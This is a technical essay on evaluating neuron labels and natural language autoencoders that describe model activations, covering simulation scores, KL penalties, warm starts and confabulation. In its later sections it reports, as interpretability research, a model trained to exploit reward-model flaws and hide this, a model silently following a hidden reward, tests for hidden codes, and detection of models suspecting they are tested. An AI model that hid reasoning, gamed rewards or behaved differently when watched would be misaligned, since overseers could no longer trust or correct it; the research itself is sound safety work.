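One can get a higher simulation score than GPT-4's by knowing which passages activate a neuron, without knowing anything about the words in them. OpenAI's files for GPT-2 XL list the five passages with the strongest activations first. On 400 neurons, predicting activity throughout these five and nowhere else gave an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 couldn't have used this rule because it never saw the order of the passages.

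Chen separates the two kinds of knowledge with a formula, which one can write as

r = r_w √((1 − s)(1 − t)) + r_b √(s t)

Here r_w is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's average, and r_b is the correlation between the passages' averages. The share of the variation that lies between passages is s for the real activations and t for the predicted ones. A label that names only a topic can raise the second term, because it identifies the right passages, but it adds little to the first. Reporting r_w separately would therefore reveal labels that identify the right topic but not which words activate the neuron.

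Chen's results show that two simulators used what the labels say, despite these shortcuts. Chen built new test data for 49 features by cutting 64-token windows at random positions, so that the peak could be anywhere in the window. The main simulator, Jev, is a commercial model that gives probabilities for fixed answer options instead of generating text. It scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 when each feature got another feature's label. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with the swapped ones.

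Jev's score had been 0.478 on the stored windows, but the features ranked similarly on both sets (rank correlation 0.73). A test planned in advance didn't show that the clue changed the order. The new windows were also longer and contained a different mix of passages, so the clue may not explain the whole drop. The safest conclusion is that a score should come with two others, one for shuffled labels and one for the best rule that ignores the labels.

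Two smaller findings matter when using scores to choose between labels. Delphi, EleutherAI's software for these tests, took 10 of its 50 test examples from those it had already shown to the explainer, which makes labels that fit only the examples shown look better than they are. And when Chen split each feature's test windows into halves, the two halves gave different best labels for 25 to 31% of features. About ten windows per feature are too few to choose reliably between similar labels.

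### Human ratings of the whole range of activations

Human raters usually see the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and judge how well a label matches them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, object that this measures only recall. The label "physical objects" would match all the top inputs of nearly any neuron in an image classifier, and the raters would never see the thousands of physical objects that leave the neuron inactive. Ratings of the top inputs fail the sanity checks for metrics that the team had proposed in earlier work, while correlation over all inputs passes them.

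Measuring this correlation using human raters is difficult because most concepts appear in few images, so false positives can outnumber correct detections. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk were wrong about 13% of the time when judging whether an image contained a concept. At that error rate, if 100 of 10,000 images contain the concept, raters would correctly flag about 87 of them and wrongly flag about 1,287 others.

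The team reduced the cost and the noise in two ways. They showed raters mostly images where the neuron was strongly active and SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, scored the concept as likely to be present, and they weighted the answers to correct for this selection. They also combined the ratings using Bayes' rule, which accounts for how rare a concept is. If a concept is present in 1% of images, the chance that it is in a given image is only 31% even after two positive ratings. These methods cut the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720.

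The study, revised in 2026 as *Beyond Top Activations*, covers two image classifiers. In the 2025 version, five methods labelled 100 neurons in each classifier, and two raters judged each of 90 images per label. The best method was Linear Explanations, which chooses concepts from a fixed list by fitting the whole range of a neuron's activations. Its labels had an average correlation of 0.19 with the neurons' activations. CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.16, while Describe-and-Dissect, MAIA (a language model agent that runs its own experiments) and INVERT (which uses the names of the classifier's categories) each averaged about 0.12.

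Linear Explanations comes from the same research group as the evaluation and uses SigLIP to choose its labels. The evaluation also uses SigLIP to choose images and weigh ratings. When the ratings were weighed without SigLIP's estimates, Linear Explanations' lead over the next-best method was small compared with the margin of error. It is clearer that language models failed to beat fixed lists. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest this is because the models see only the strongest exemplars and write labels that are too specific, and because the quality of their labels varies more.

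The team chose the five methods using an automated comparison of eight, in which MILAN came last on both networks, with correlations of 0.09 and 0.02. MILAN's labels had matched human annotations more closely than the annotators matched one another, so agreement with annotators was a poor guide to accuracy here.

Crowd workers may also share the explainers' preference for familiar wording. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that people without specialist knowledge may favour simple labels over more complex ones. For example, raters who don't know what an ungulate is can't confirm that a neuron responds to ungulates.

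### How much of the error comes from natural wording

A label that is too broad might reflect the prior, but it can also have other causes. For the neuron that was active on "themselves" but not on "herself", GPT-4 may have chosen "reflexive pronouns" because it is a common phrase. Or the exemplars may not have included "herself", in which case nothing in them contradicted the label.

The choice of exemplars had a large effect in the one fairly direct measurement of it. In FIND, GPT-4's success rate on concepts rose from 0.56 to 0.89 when it received good exemplars, although the model and its habits of wording stayed the same. The prior is also unlikely to be the main cause of the errors that Oikarinen and colleagues attribute to top exemplars, because those labels are too specific and a preference for probable text usually favours general ones.

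Neurons with several meanings are another source of error. Linear Explanations can describe a neuron with a weighted sum, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. In a version that chose from the dataset's own category names, allowing such sums raised the automated correlation from 0.18 to 0.29 on one network, where the sums averaged about four concepts, and from 0.27 to 0.32 on the other, where they averaged about two. Some of this gain comes from the extra freedom to fit the data. But the sums are also less natural than ordinary labels, so part of the gain may reflect accuracy that is lost when a label must be a single familiar phrase.

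Weak tests can also hide real errors or report false ones. "Names of people" nearly passes despite its 364 mistakes when the inactive examples are random, and a correct label looks wrong when the simulator applies it incorrectly.

The vague phrases in OpenAI's labels and the gap between GPT-4's descriptions and its code in FIND are the best hints about how wording affects labels. Both show that ordinary language often blurs or omits details, but neither establishes that a weaker prior would have led the same explainer to a better label. The size of that effect is unknown.

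### An experiment that would isolate the prior

Measuring the effect requires changing the weight on the prior and nothing else. One would keep the neurons, exemplars, explainer and candidate labels the same, and choose among the candidates with MILAN's weighted PMI, writing λ as 1 − α:

score(d) = log p(d | E) − (1 − α) log p(d)

Here α is the weight on the prior, from 0 (no influence) to 1 (the explainer's own preference). The experiment would have four steps:

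1. For several hundred neurons, have an explainer with accessible probabilities write a few hundred labels from one fixed exemplar set. Add labels that it would rarely write, such as lists of word fragments and labels by people who studied the neuron.
2. Estimate p(d) for each label by averaging its probability over the exemplar sets of many other neurons.
3. For each value of α from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, select the label with the highest score.
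4. Test the selected labels on activations that played no part in writing them. The test passages should cover all levels of activation and include near misses, and shuffled labels should serve as a control.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the selected labels have an average correlation of 0.40 when the prior has a weight of 1, and that this average peaks at 0.46 when the weight is 0.6. Suppose also that the best label in each pool, picked using separate passages so that luck doesn't inflate the figure, averages 0.60. Better selection could then raise the average by 0.20. The full prior accounts for 0.06 of that difference, and the explainer's poor judgement of fit accounts for the other 0.14. The gap between 0.60 and a perfect score comes from the pool, the exemplars, the limits of short labels and errors in the test. If the average were about the same at every weight, favouring natural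 wording would reduce accuracy very little, at least for these candidates.

The simulator could distort the result because it is also a language model and may apply familiar phrases more reliably than odd ones. An accurate but strange label would then score low because the simulator misread it. A simple program could replace the simulator for labels that are lists of words or spelling patterns, and people could check a sample of the other labels. Repeating the experiment on functions like those in FIND, each with one known trigger, would remove the effect of multiple meanings.

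These evaluations varied the network, the evidence, the labelling method or the test data, but not the weight on the prior. The MILAN team did compare two weights, equivalent to 1 and 0.8 here, but judged the labels by their similarity to human annotations. Wang and colleagues tried eleven values of lambda in the same formula, but for image captions. Neither comparison measures how the accuracy of neuron labels on new activations changes with the weight, though someone may have run that experiment elsewhere.

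## Training a model to describe activations under a KL penalty

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, again let developers adjust the weight on natural wording, but this weight applies while a model learns to write descriptions, not when a method chooses among finished labels. While a neuron's label covers whatever activates the neuron across many inputs, a natural language autoencoder describes the activation vector at a single position of one input. It therefore uses no exemplar set, and each position gets its own description.

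Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". The description of the vector at the line break already mentioned "rabbit", the word the model later used to end the second line. To test whether this content affected the model, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description. They turned both versions back into vectors and shifted the model's activation by the difference. The edit worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

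### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

Training needs three copies of one language model, as Anthropic explains. The target model stays fixed and supplies the activation vectors. The verbalizer turns a vector into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a vector. One round trip has four steps:

1. The target model reads part of a text, and the researchers record the vector h at the last position. For the Claude models, they used a layer two-thirds of the way through the network. They rescale h to a length of 1.
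2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for four or five snippets describing a vector. The vector itself takes the place of one token's embedding in this prompt. The verbalizer then samples a description z, token by token.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one under study, reads z. A learned linear map, plus a constant, converts its activation at the final token into a reconstruction, ĥ(z).
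4. The squared distance between h and ĥ(z) gives the error.

The loss is the average error over many vectors and sampled descriptions:

L = E ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average vector, h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.8 and the reconstructions give 0.2, the FVE is 0.75. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and a description that didn't help with reconstruction would score about 0.

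The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and the original vectors as targets. The verbalizer can't learn this way because the error doesn't change smoothly as one word replaces another. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, in which a model tries out several outputs and training makes the better ones more probable. The reward is the negative of the error:

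r(h, z) = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

For open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several descriptions of the same vector and compares their rewards. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, followed this recipe for Qwen3-8B, training for 500 steps with eight descriptions for each of 256 vectors per step. The verbalizer and reconstructor train at the same time, so the reconstructor adapts as the verbalizer's descriptions change. A developer who replicated the method reports in *Exploring generalization in NLAs* that a verbalizer learns to exploit a fixed reconstructor. Constantly updating the reconstructor made the reward too noisy, so the developer retrained it every 10 steps.

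### Why the loss permits unreadable text

The loss rewards any text from which the reconstructor can recover the vector, whether or not the text is grammatical, meaningful or true. In principle, the describing model could learn to output "seven blue doors" for every vector from a passage about Korean history, and the reconstructor would learn to decode it.

A verbalizer could also score well by copying the input, because the reconstructor starts as part of the target model and reading the same words puts it in a similar state. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of the input, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. They also built a verbalizer that receives the vectors from 12 consecutive positions. It reached about 0.8, but its descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the input on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version.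 A fairly high FVE can therefore come from text that reveals nothing beyond the input.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some copying too, but it didn't dominate. Their verbalizer couldn't copy a whole input, because its descriptions had fewer than 500 tokens and the inputs were longer.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object more generally that a successful reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify a vector, but not that the text describes it correctly. A library's shelf mark similarly leads to the right book without describing its contents. The objection applies to readable descriptions as well as codes, so it doesn't argue for or against preferring natural wording. It does mean that the reward r measures only how well the vector can be recovered from the text.

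### How the KL penalty measures drift

Two things keep the descriptions readable: supervised training before the reinforcement learning, and a penalty for moving away from a reference model's word probabilities. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If the verbalizer gives a description the probability π(z | h) and the reference model gives it ref(z | h), the divergence is

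KL(π ‖ ref) = Σ π(z | h) × log( π(z | h) / ref(z | h) )

summed over all possible texts. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the reference chooses between two wordings with equal probability, while the verbalizer uses the first 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.5), or 0.37. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so training estimates the divergence from the descriptions that the verbalizer samples.

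The penalty averages over texts the verbalizer writes, not texts the reference would write. The divergence is therefore large if the verbalizer writes text that the reference would almost never produce, but much smaller if it only stops using most of the reference's wordings. For example, if the reference assigns equal probability to 100 texts and the verbalizer always writes the same one, the divergence is log 100, or only about 4.6 nats. This makes the penalty much better at preventing strange text than at preserving variety.

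### The best verbalizer under the penalty

The verbalizer's training objective is its average reward minus β times the divergence, where β is the penalty weight:

J(π) = Σ π(z | h) × r(h, z) − β × KL(π ‖ ref)

To find the distribution that maximizes this, define

π*(z | h) = ref(z | h) × exp( r(h, z) / β ) / Z(h)

where Z(h) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

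r(h, z) = β log( π*(z | h) / ref(z | h) ) + β log Z(h)

Substituting this into the objective makes the reference probabilities cancel:

J(π) = β log Z(h) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the verbalizer, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* also presents reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as minimizing a KL divergence.

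In logarithms, the best distribution is

log π*(z | h) = log ref(z | h) + r(h, z) / β − log Z(h)

The log probability of a description is again the sum of a prior term and a measure of fit, as it was when Bayes' rule was applied to MILAN's score. *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* presents this interpretation. A high β keeps the verbalizer close to the reference model, while a β near 0 trains it almost only to maximize the reward.

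If one description is 100 times less probable than another under the reference, its reward must be higher by β log 100, or 4.6β, to offset this. Replacing "animals" with "ungulates", which made a label 1,000 times less probable in an earlier example, would require a reward increase of 6.9β.

The next table applies the formula to three invented descriptions of one vector. The last three columns give log ref + r/β, and the highest value in each column is in bold.

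| Description | Probability under the reference | Reward | β = 0.03 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| familiar but vague | 0.1 | −0.30 | **−12.3** | −32.3 | −62.3 |
| precise but unusual | 0.001 | −0.25 | −15.2 | **−31.9** | −56.9 |
| garbled code | 0.000000001 | −0.15 | −25.7 | −35.7 | **−50.7** |

The precise description becomes more probable than the vague one when β falls below about 0.011, and the garbled code becomes the most probable when β falls below about 0.007, so the useful range can be narrow. The verbalizer samples from the whole distribution instead of always writing the most probable text. At a β of 0.01, with only these three texts available, it would write the precise description 59% of the time, the vague one 40% and the code about 1%.

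In practice, training only approximates this result, because it stops before the verbalizer reaches the best distribution and because the rewards keep changing as the reconstructor learns.

### The warm start

A KL penalty can preserve readable text only if the reference model already writes readable text. An unmodified copy of the target model doesn't, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its descriptions were nonsensical and that training was unstable. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as FVE rose, which is direct evidence that better reconstruction doesn't require readable text.

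They therefore added a warm start, a stage of supervised training on ready-made texts. They cut ordinary passages off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 for the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next words, with a focus on what the model must be "thinking about" where the text ends. One passage, about the arrest of Korean officials in 1519, broke off in the middle of the word "Joseon". Claude's text mentioned the unfinished name, the formal historical style, and the move to a cabinet meeting on the following day.

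The verbalizer then learned to produce these texts from the activation vectors, and the reconstructor learned to produce the vectors from the texts. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 before any reinforcement learning.

In this procedure, Claude inferred from the passage what a model might be using, without seeing the vectors, so its texts may include things that the vectors don't encode. This is one possible source of specific but false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. They tried to limit the problem by using mostly ordinary passages instead of chats, since chats would encourage Claude to guess at an assistant's thoughts.

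The style of these texts persists through later training. Claude wrote short paragraphs with topic headings, and the finished verbalizer does too. The prompt also required the last paragraph to cover the very end of the passage, and the last paragraph of the couplet's description still opens with "Final token". The sample descriptions that Bazzani and Mossing print from their own verbalizers end the same way. Their warm-start texts, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, contained two or three features each, and the samples have three paragraphs. Information about the final token probably helps reconstruction, so the reward may favour mentioning it, but the set phrase most likely comes from the warm start.

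### The choice of reference model

According to Šekrst and Geld, the reference for the KL penalty is the verbalizer after the warm start. Bazzani and Mossing likewise measure the divergence from the checkpoint at which reinforcement learning begins, and they set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.01. Although Mossing also worked on the original method, the weight for the Claude models may have been different, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose training settings separately for each model.

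The effect of a KL weight of 0.01 depends on the scale of the rewards. GRPO usually subtracts the average reward of each group of descriptions and divides by their standard deviation, so two descriptions typically differ by about 1. On that scale, an advantage of only 0.046 offsets the penalty for one word choice that is 100 times less probable under the reference, and a slightly better reconstruction could provide that. Offsetting the penalty for 100 such choices takes an advantage of 4.6, which is more than four standard deviations. A light penalty can therefore allow many unusual words while still ruling out text that is strange throughout.

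Because of this rescaling, the same β can be strict in one system and lenient in another. Developers can also let β vary. The lecture from RLHF Book describes a controller that raises β when the divergence exceeds a target and lowers it when the divergence falls below the target.

Chalnev independently developed a similar method, Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles, at about the same time. It also trains a verbalizer and a reconstructor on the round trip, after a supervised stage. But its penalty measures the distance from the original language model, which is given only the text of the description, not the activation vector. The penalty term, log ref(z), is therefore a prior in the strict sense.

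Anthropic's reference model also receives the vector h, so log ref(z | h) includes everything the verbalizer learned about vectors during the warm start. Like the probabilities from MILAN's captioner, the reference model's probabilities mix how well a description fits the input with a preference for common wording.

The choice of reference model changes which descriptions the penalty discourages. Suppose the original model gives "Joseon" a probability of 0.00001 at some point in a description, while the warm-started verbalizer, which has received a vector from the passage on Korean history, gives it 0.01. The log probabilities are −11.5 and −4.6, so writing "Joseon" would need a reward 6.9β larger under Chalnev's penalty than under one that uses the warm-started verbalizer as the reference. A reference without the vector penalizes specific content even when it is true. Giving the reference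 the vector reduces this penalty but also preserves mistakes and habits from the warm start.

The supervised stages also differ. Chalnev's verbalizer first learned to answer questions about activations and to predict nearby words, and its later descriptions are mostly guesses at the surrounding text. They often keep the structure of the input but change the details. For example, Alice giving away apples becomes Sarah giving away marbles. Even so, Chalnev could use the descriptions to pick out the right vector from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. A description can evidently identify a vector reliably while being wrong about the people and objects in the passage, as Šekrst and Geld argue in general terms.

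### Better reconstruction and worse writing

Reinforcement learning roughly doubles the FVE. The Claude autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, and one for Google's open model Gemma-3-27B went from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Autoencoders for other open models reach similar figures. The one that Fraser-Taliente's team released for Qwen2.5-7B reaches 0.752 on the kind of data it trained on, according to kitft in *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*. One for Qwen3.6-27B rose from 0.53 to about 0.78 over 800 steps, according to the pseudonymous developer ceselder in *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*.

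Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that FVE grows roughly logarithmically with the number of training steps, so each doubling of training time adds about the same amount.

The descriptions also became more informative on five tests with known answers, which checked whether a reader could recover things such as a user's traits. Some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Claude Opus 4.6. Of the three Claude models' autoencoders, the one for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE but the best results on four of the five tests, so FVE is a poor guide for comparing target models.

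In Bazzani and Mossing's runs, every test improved during the first 100 training steps, but two then declined while reconstruction kept improving. One checked whether a description mentioned a plausible technique for the maths problem the model was solving, and the other whether it revealed the period in which a passage was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace details useful to a reader with details that improve reconstruction more. The reference can't fully prevent this, because a modest reward advantage is enough to outweigh a modest difference in probability.

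Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that writing quality fell steadily throughout training, which they say is unsurprising because nothing rewards good writing. Under the formula, the KL penalty limits this decline but does not prevent it, because the best verbalizer still produces text that is less probable under the reference wherever the gain in reward is large enough.

The form of the reward may also matter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied a logarithm to the reward, originally to reduce the influence of a few very large errors. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower, but writing and coherence were much better at the same FVE. This is possibly because, on a logarithmic scale, halving a small error raises the reward as much as halving a large one, which could have the same effect as a lower β late in training. This explanation is uncertain because GRPO's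 rescaling would cancel much of that effect.

### Tests for hidden codes

Readable text can still contain a code that a human reader would miss. For example, the verbalizer might pass information to the reconstructor through the order of its paragraphs or its choice of synonyms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by altering finished descriptions, giving the altered versions to the reconstructor, and measuring the change in FVE.

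| Change to the description | What it would disrupt | Effect on FVE |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the paragraphs | a code in their order | small drop |
| Paraphrasing | a code in the exact wording | small drop |
| Translating into French | a code in English words or spelling | small drop |
| Rewriting for coherence | contradictory claims | substantial drop |
| Summarizing in two or three sentences | most details | substantial drop |

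The drops in the first three rows didn't grow during training, although they would be expected to if a code were developing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of hidden codes. They attribute the larger drops in the last two rows to the information these changes remove.

The tests are good evidence against codes that depend on wording or order, but they can't rule out a code in the claims themselves. For example, if a king's name came to signal a formal style to the reconstructor, a French translation would keep both the name and the signal. The coherence result is consistent with such a code, though it doesn't establish one. Removing contradictions made reconstruction worse, even though two contradictory claims can't both be true.

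Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect enough training to lead to hidden codes, although they haven't seen this in their runs. They credit the warm start with preventing them early in training. They don't report how the results of these tests change with β, which would show how much the penalty contributes.

### How much of a description the reconstructor needs

A 2026 experiment tested whether the descriptions are longer than they need to be. The pseudonymous researcher syvb, in *NLA length penalty*, released several autoencoders for Qwen3-8B that differ in how strongly training discourages long descriptions. The reward was

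r(h, z) − c × (number of tokens in z)

where c sets the strength of the length penalty. All versions began from the same warm start and had 250 steps of reinforcement learning.

| Length penalty c | Tokens, compared with no length penalty | Change in FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 28% fewer | +0.007 |
| 0.002 | about 40% fewer | −0.015 |

More than a quarter of the text could therefore be removed without measurably harming reconstruction. The increase of 0.007 is too small to show that shorter descriptions are better.

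The figures need some caution because they come from one fairly small model, and at both of these settings the descriptions were still getting shorter when training stopped. The experiment also used a reimplementation that differs slightly from the original. In the version that ceselder documents in *nanonla-l24-av-qwen3-8b*, the activation vector is added to the network's first layer instead of replacing an embedding.

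syvb suggests that large parts of the descriptions may do nothing for reconstruction and be there to satisfy the KL penalty. The formula makes this plausible. If the warm-start texts usually have five paragraphs, a description that stops after three is improbable under the reference, even when the last two add nothing. Without a length penalty, the verbalizer has no reason to pay that price. With one, an extra token is worth writing only if it raises the reward by more than c, or if leaving it out would make the text much less probable under the reference.

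But the KL penalty isn't the only possible cause. Some of the saving came from expressing the same ideas in fewer words. A useless sentence doesn't harm reconstruction, so a verbalizer that starts out wordy might stay wordy even without a KL penalty. Training at several values of β with c at 0 would help separate these explanations. If the KL penalty is responsible, descriptions should get shorter as β falls.

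At the highest setting, c = 0.03, FVE fell below its level after the warm start. The descriptions were usually a few words repeating the end of the input, and some were empty. So when descriptions must be short, the most useful content for reconstruction is something the reader already knows. A suspicion that the model is being tested might take up only a small part of the vector, and a length penalty could remove it early even though it matters a great deal to an auditor.

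A later autoencoder, *NLA v3*, keeps the KL penalty, with a weight of 0.03, but cuts off each description at a random point between 1 and 120 tokens during training. The verbalizer therefore learns to put the content that most helps reconstruction first. The *NLA v3* interface shows the FVE that the reconstructor reaches from the first line, the first two lines, and so on, so readers can see where more text stops improving the reconstruction.

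## Fluent but false descriptions of activations, and attempted repairs

The warm start and the KL penalty keep an autoencoder's descriptions readable, but many of these descriptions contain false claims. A false claim that is specific and fluent, such as an invented quotation, is called a confabulation. Readers can catch many confabulations by comparing the description with the input, but they can't check claims about what a model plans or suspects this way, and those claims interest an auditor most.

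### Right themes and wrong details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied confabulation by running the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary passages. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each description into claims about the passage and judged each one. Claims about the theme of a passage were right more often than claims about specific details, such as quotations. False claims were usually related to the passage, as when one description correctly placed a passage among Korean historical records but cited a chronicle, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that didn't appear in it.

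The share of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning, even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente's team takes the flat trend as a sign that reinforcement learning doesn't directly encourage confabulation.

The team then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, so the reconstructor can't reliably identify which claims in a particular description are true. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more often true, so repetition is some evidence that a claim is true. But neighboring activations have a lot in common, so the same error could also appear several times.

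The warm start probably explains why the verbalizer supplies details. The prompt for the warm-start texts invited Claude to include specific examples, which Claude could copy from the passage, but the verbalizer receives only a vector. If the vector encodes that a passage is about a Korean dynasty but not which king the passage mentions, the verbalizer may still name a king, because a description without such details would be improbable under the reference model. It will tend to write a probable name, even if it is wrong.

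Many activation vectors do seem to lack details. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this with probes, simple linear models trained to read a particular fact from an activation vector. On activations from Qwen2.5-7B, the probes' accuracy after correction for chance was about 6% for specific facts and about 18% for the general topic.

### Evidence that the descriptions are useful

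Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes rather than trusting individual claims, and confirming anything important by another method. They defend the autoencoders by citing cases in which other evidence agreed with the descriptions.

Some of this evidence comes from steering, or adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behavior. The edit that changed a rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" is fairly weak evidence, because the edited description contained the word "mouse" and may have just made that word more likely. In a second experiment, the team gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token in the formula and steered with the difference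 between the two reconstructions. This produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector, although the edit included neither "odd" nor any number.

The effect is fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered how often the model chose even numbers in the first place, and the experiment didn't seem to work through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld also point out that the added vector may act like a new instruction in the prompt, in which case the experiment wouldn't show that the original activation represented a belief about rewards.

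Descriptions also agreed well with the sparse autoencoder features that were active on the same tokens. But these features usually represent broad concepts, so the agreement is stronger evidence for a description's themes than for its details.

The audits provide more practical evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the model began its answer, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This led the team to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

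In a larger test, language model agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model and to hide this. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations sometimes found the root cause without access to the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The descriptions did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviors the agents found.

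The team also used descriptions to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They described 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. This flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own output. Two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts were also flagged, because they were conversations about designing evaluations. The share of flagged transcripts rose when the team steered the model toward the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. More realistic prompts also tended to lower it.

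Šekrst and Geld accept that some state inside the model differs between tests and real use. But a state that tracks artificial prompts or benchmark formats would respond to the same changes, so these results don't confirm the verbalizer's description of the model as believing it is in a test. Successful case studies also don't show how many other leads from descriptions turn out to be wrong.

### An autoencoder trained on false texts

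The warm start gives descriptions their style, and it may also determine how accurate they are. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reviews an experiment that changed only the warm-start texts. Two researchers used Anthropic's released code to train two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B. For one, they had Claude write the usual texts about each passage. For the other, they told Claude to write statements related to the passage but entirely false. Given a notice about a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude traced the craft to Portuguese fishing villages.

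Claude Opus 4.8 then scored the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new passages, giving partial credit for partly true ones. The researchers call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the passage, but "accurate" is clearer, since the false texts also read naturally.

| | Usual warm-start texts | False warm-start texts |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
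| Accuracy of claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Accuracy of claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap in reconstruction but not in accuracy. By this measure, 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims were still inaccurate at the end. The first autoencoder's claims also became much less accurate, even though its reconstructions improved. Natural wording and accuracy must therefore have different sources. Both autoencoders learned natural wording from Claude's texts, but only one set of texts was accurate, and the reconstruction reward did little to make up for the difference.

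Reinforcement learning was strong enough to change the text, so weak training doesn't explain why the false claims survived. In a related run, the researchers ended every warm-start text with the same sentence, a demand for the destruction of Carthage, and training eliminated it in fewer than 100 steps. A fixed sentence takes up space in a description of at most 150 tokens and gives the reconstructor no information about the vector.

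False claims can be informative if they vary with the passage. For example, a false statement about the origins of a textile craft still indicates that the passage is about textiles. Claude also usually quoted the last word of a passage correctly, even when everything else was false. When the researchers trained another autoencoder using only the last paragraph of the ordinary texts, which covers the final token, it reached an FVE of 0.67, so a few correct words may account for most of the reconstruction quality.

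These numbers come from one small model and 20,000 training documents, so they may not apply to larger autoencoders. The researchers report much higher accuracy for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 autoencoder: 64% for claims about themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Its FVE was only 0.61, so better reconstruction didn't go with better accuracy in this comparison either.

### Identification and discrimination

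Denamganaï distinguishes two uses of a description. A reader might use it to pick an activation out of many (identification) or to tell a true statement about the activation from a similar false one (discrimination). The training loss compares each reconstruction with a single target and never compares two accounts of the same activation, so Denamganaï predicted that descriptions would work well for identification and poorly for discrimination.

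The test used a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 conversations between users and chatbots. Another language model edited the verbalizer's descriptions to make one claim false, usually by changing a word or two. In one description, it changed "trademark" to "copyright" and left the other eight claims unchanged. The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into vectors, and the test picked the version whose vector had the smaller angle to the real activation. A human reader would have a harder task, because the reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer and the comparison uses the real activation.

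The original descriptions identified their own activation among all 40 in 95.0% of cases (chance is 2.5%), and the versions with a false claim did so in 94.9%. In direct comparisons, the original matched the activation better than a false version only 60.2% of the time. With 35 usable conversations, the 95% confidence interval is 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

The table shows how much each change increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation.

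| Text given to the reconstructor | Average increase in error |
|---|---|
| Original description with one word swapped mechanically | 0.05° |
| Original description with one claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase that keeps every claim | 1.78° |
| Description of a different conversation | 23.86° |

A true description in different words therefore did about 30 times as much damage as a false description in nearly the same words.

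Geometry explains why the false claim costs so little. The reconstruction from the original description already misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves the reconstruction by only 1.6 degrees, and it moves almost at a right angle to the existing error. For an exact right angle, the new error follows from

cos(new error) = cos(old error) × cos(movement)

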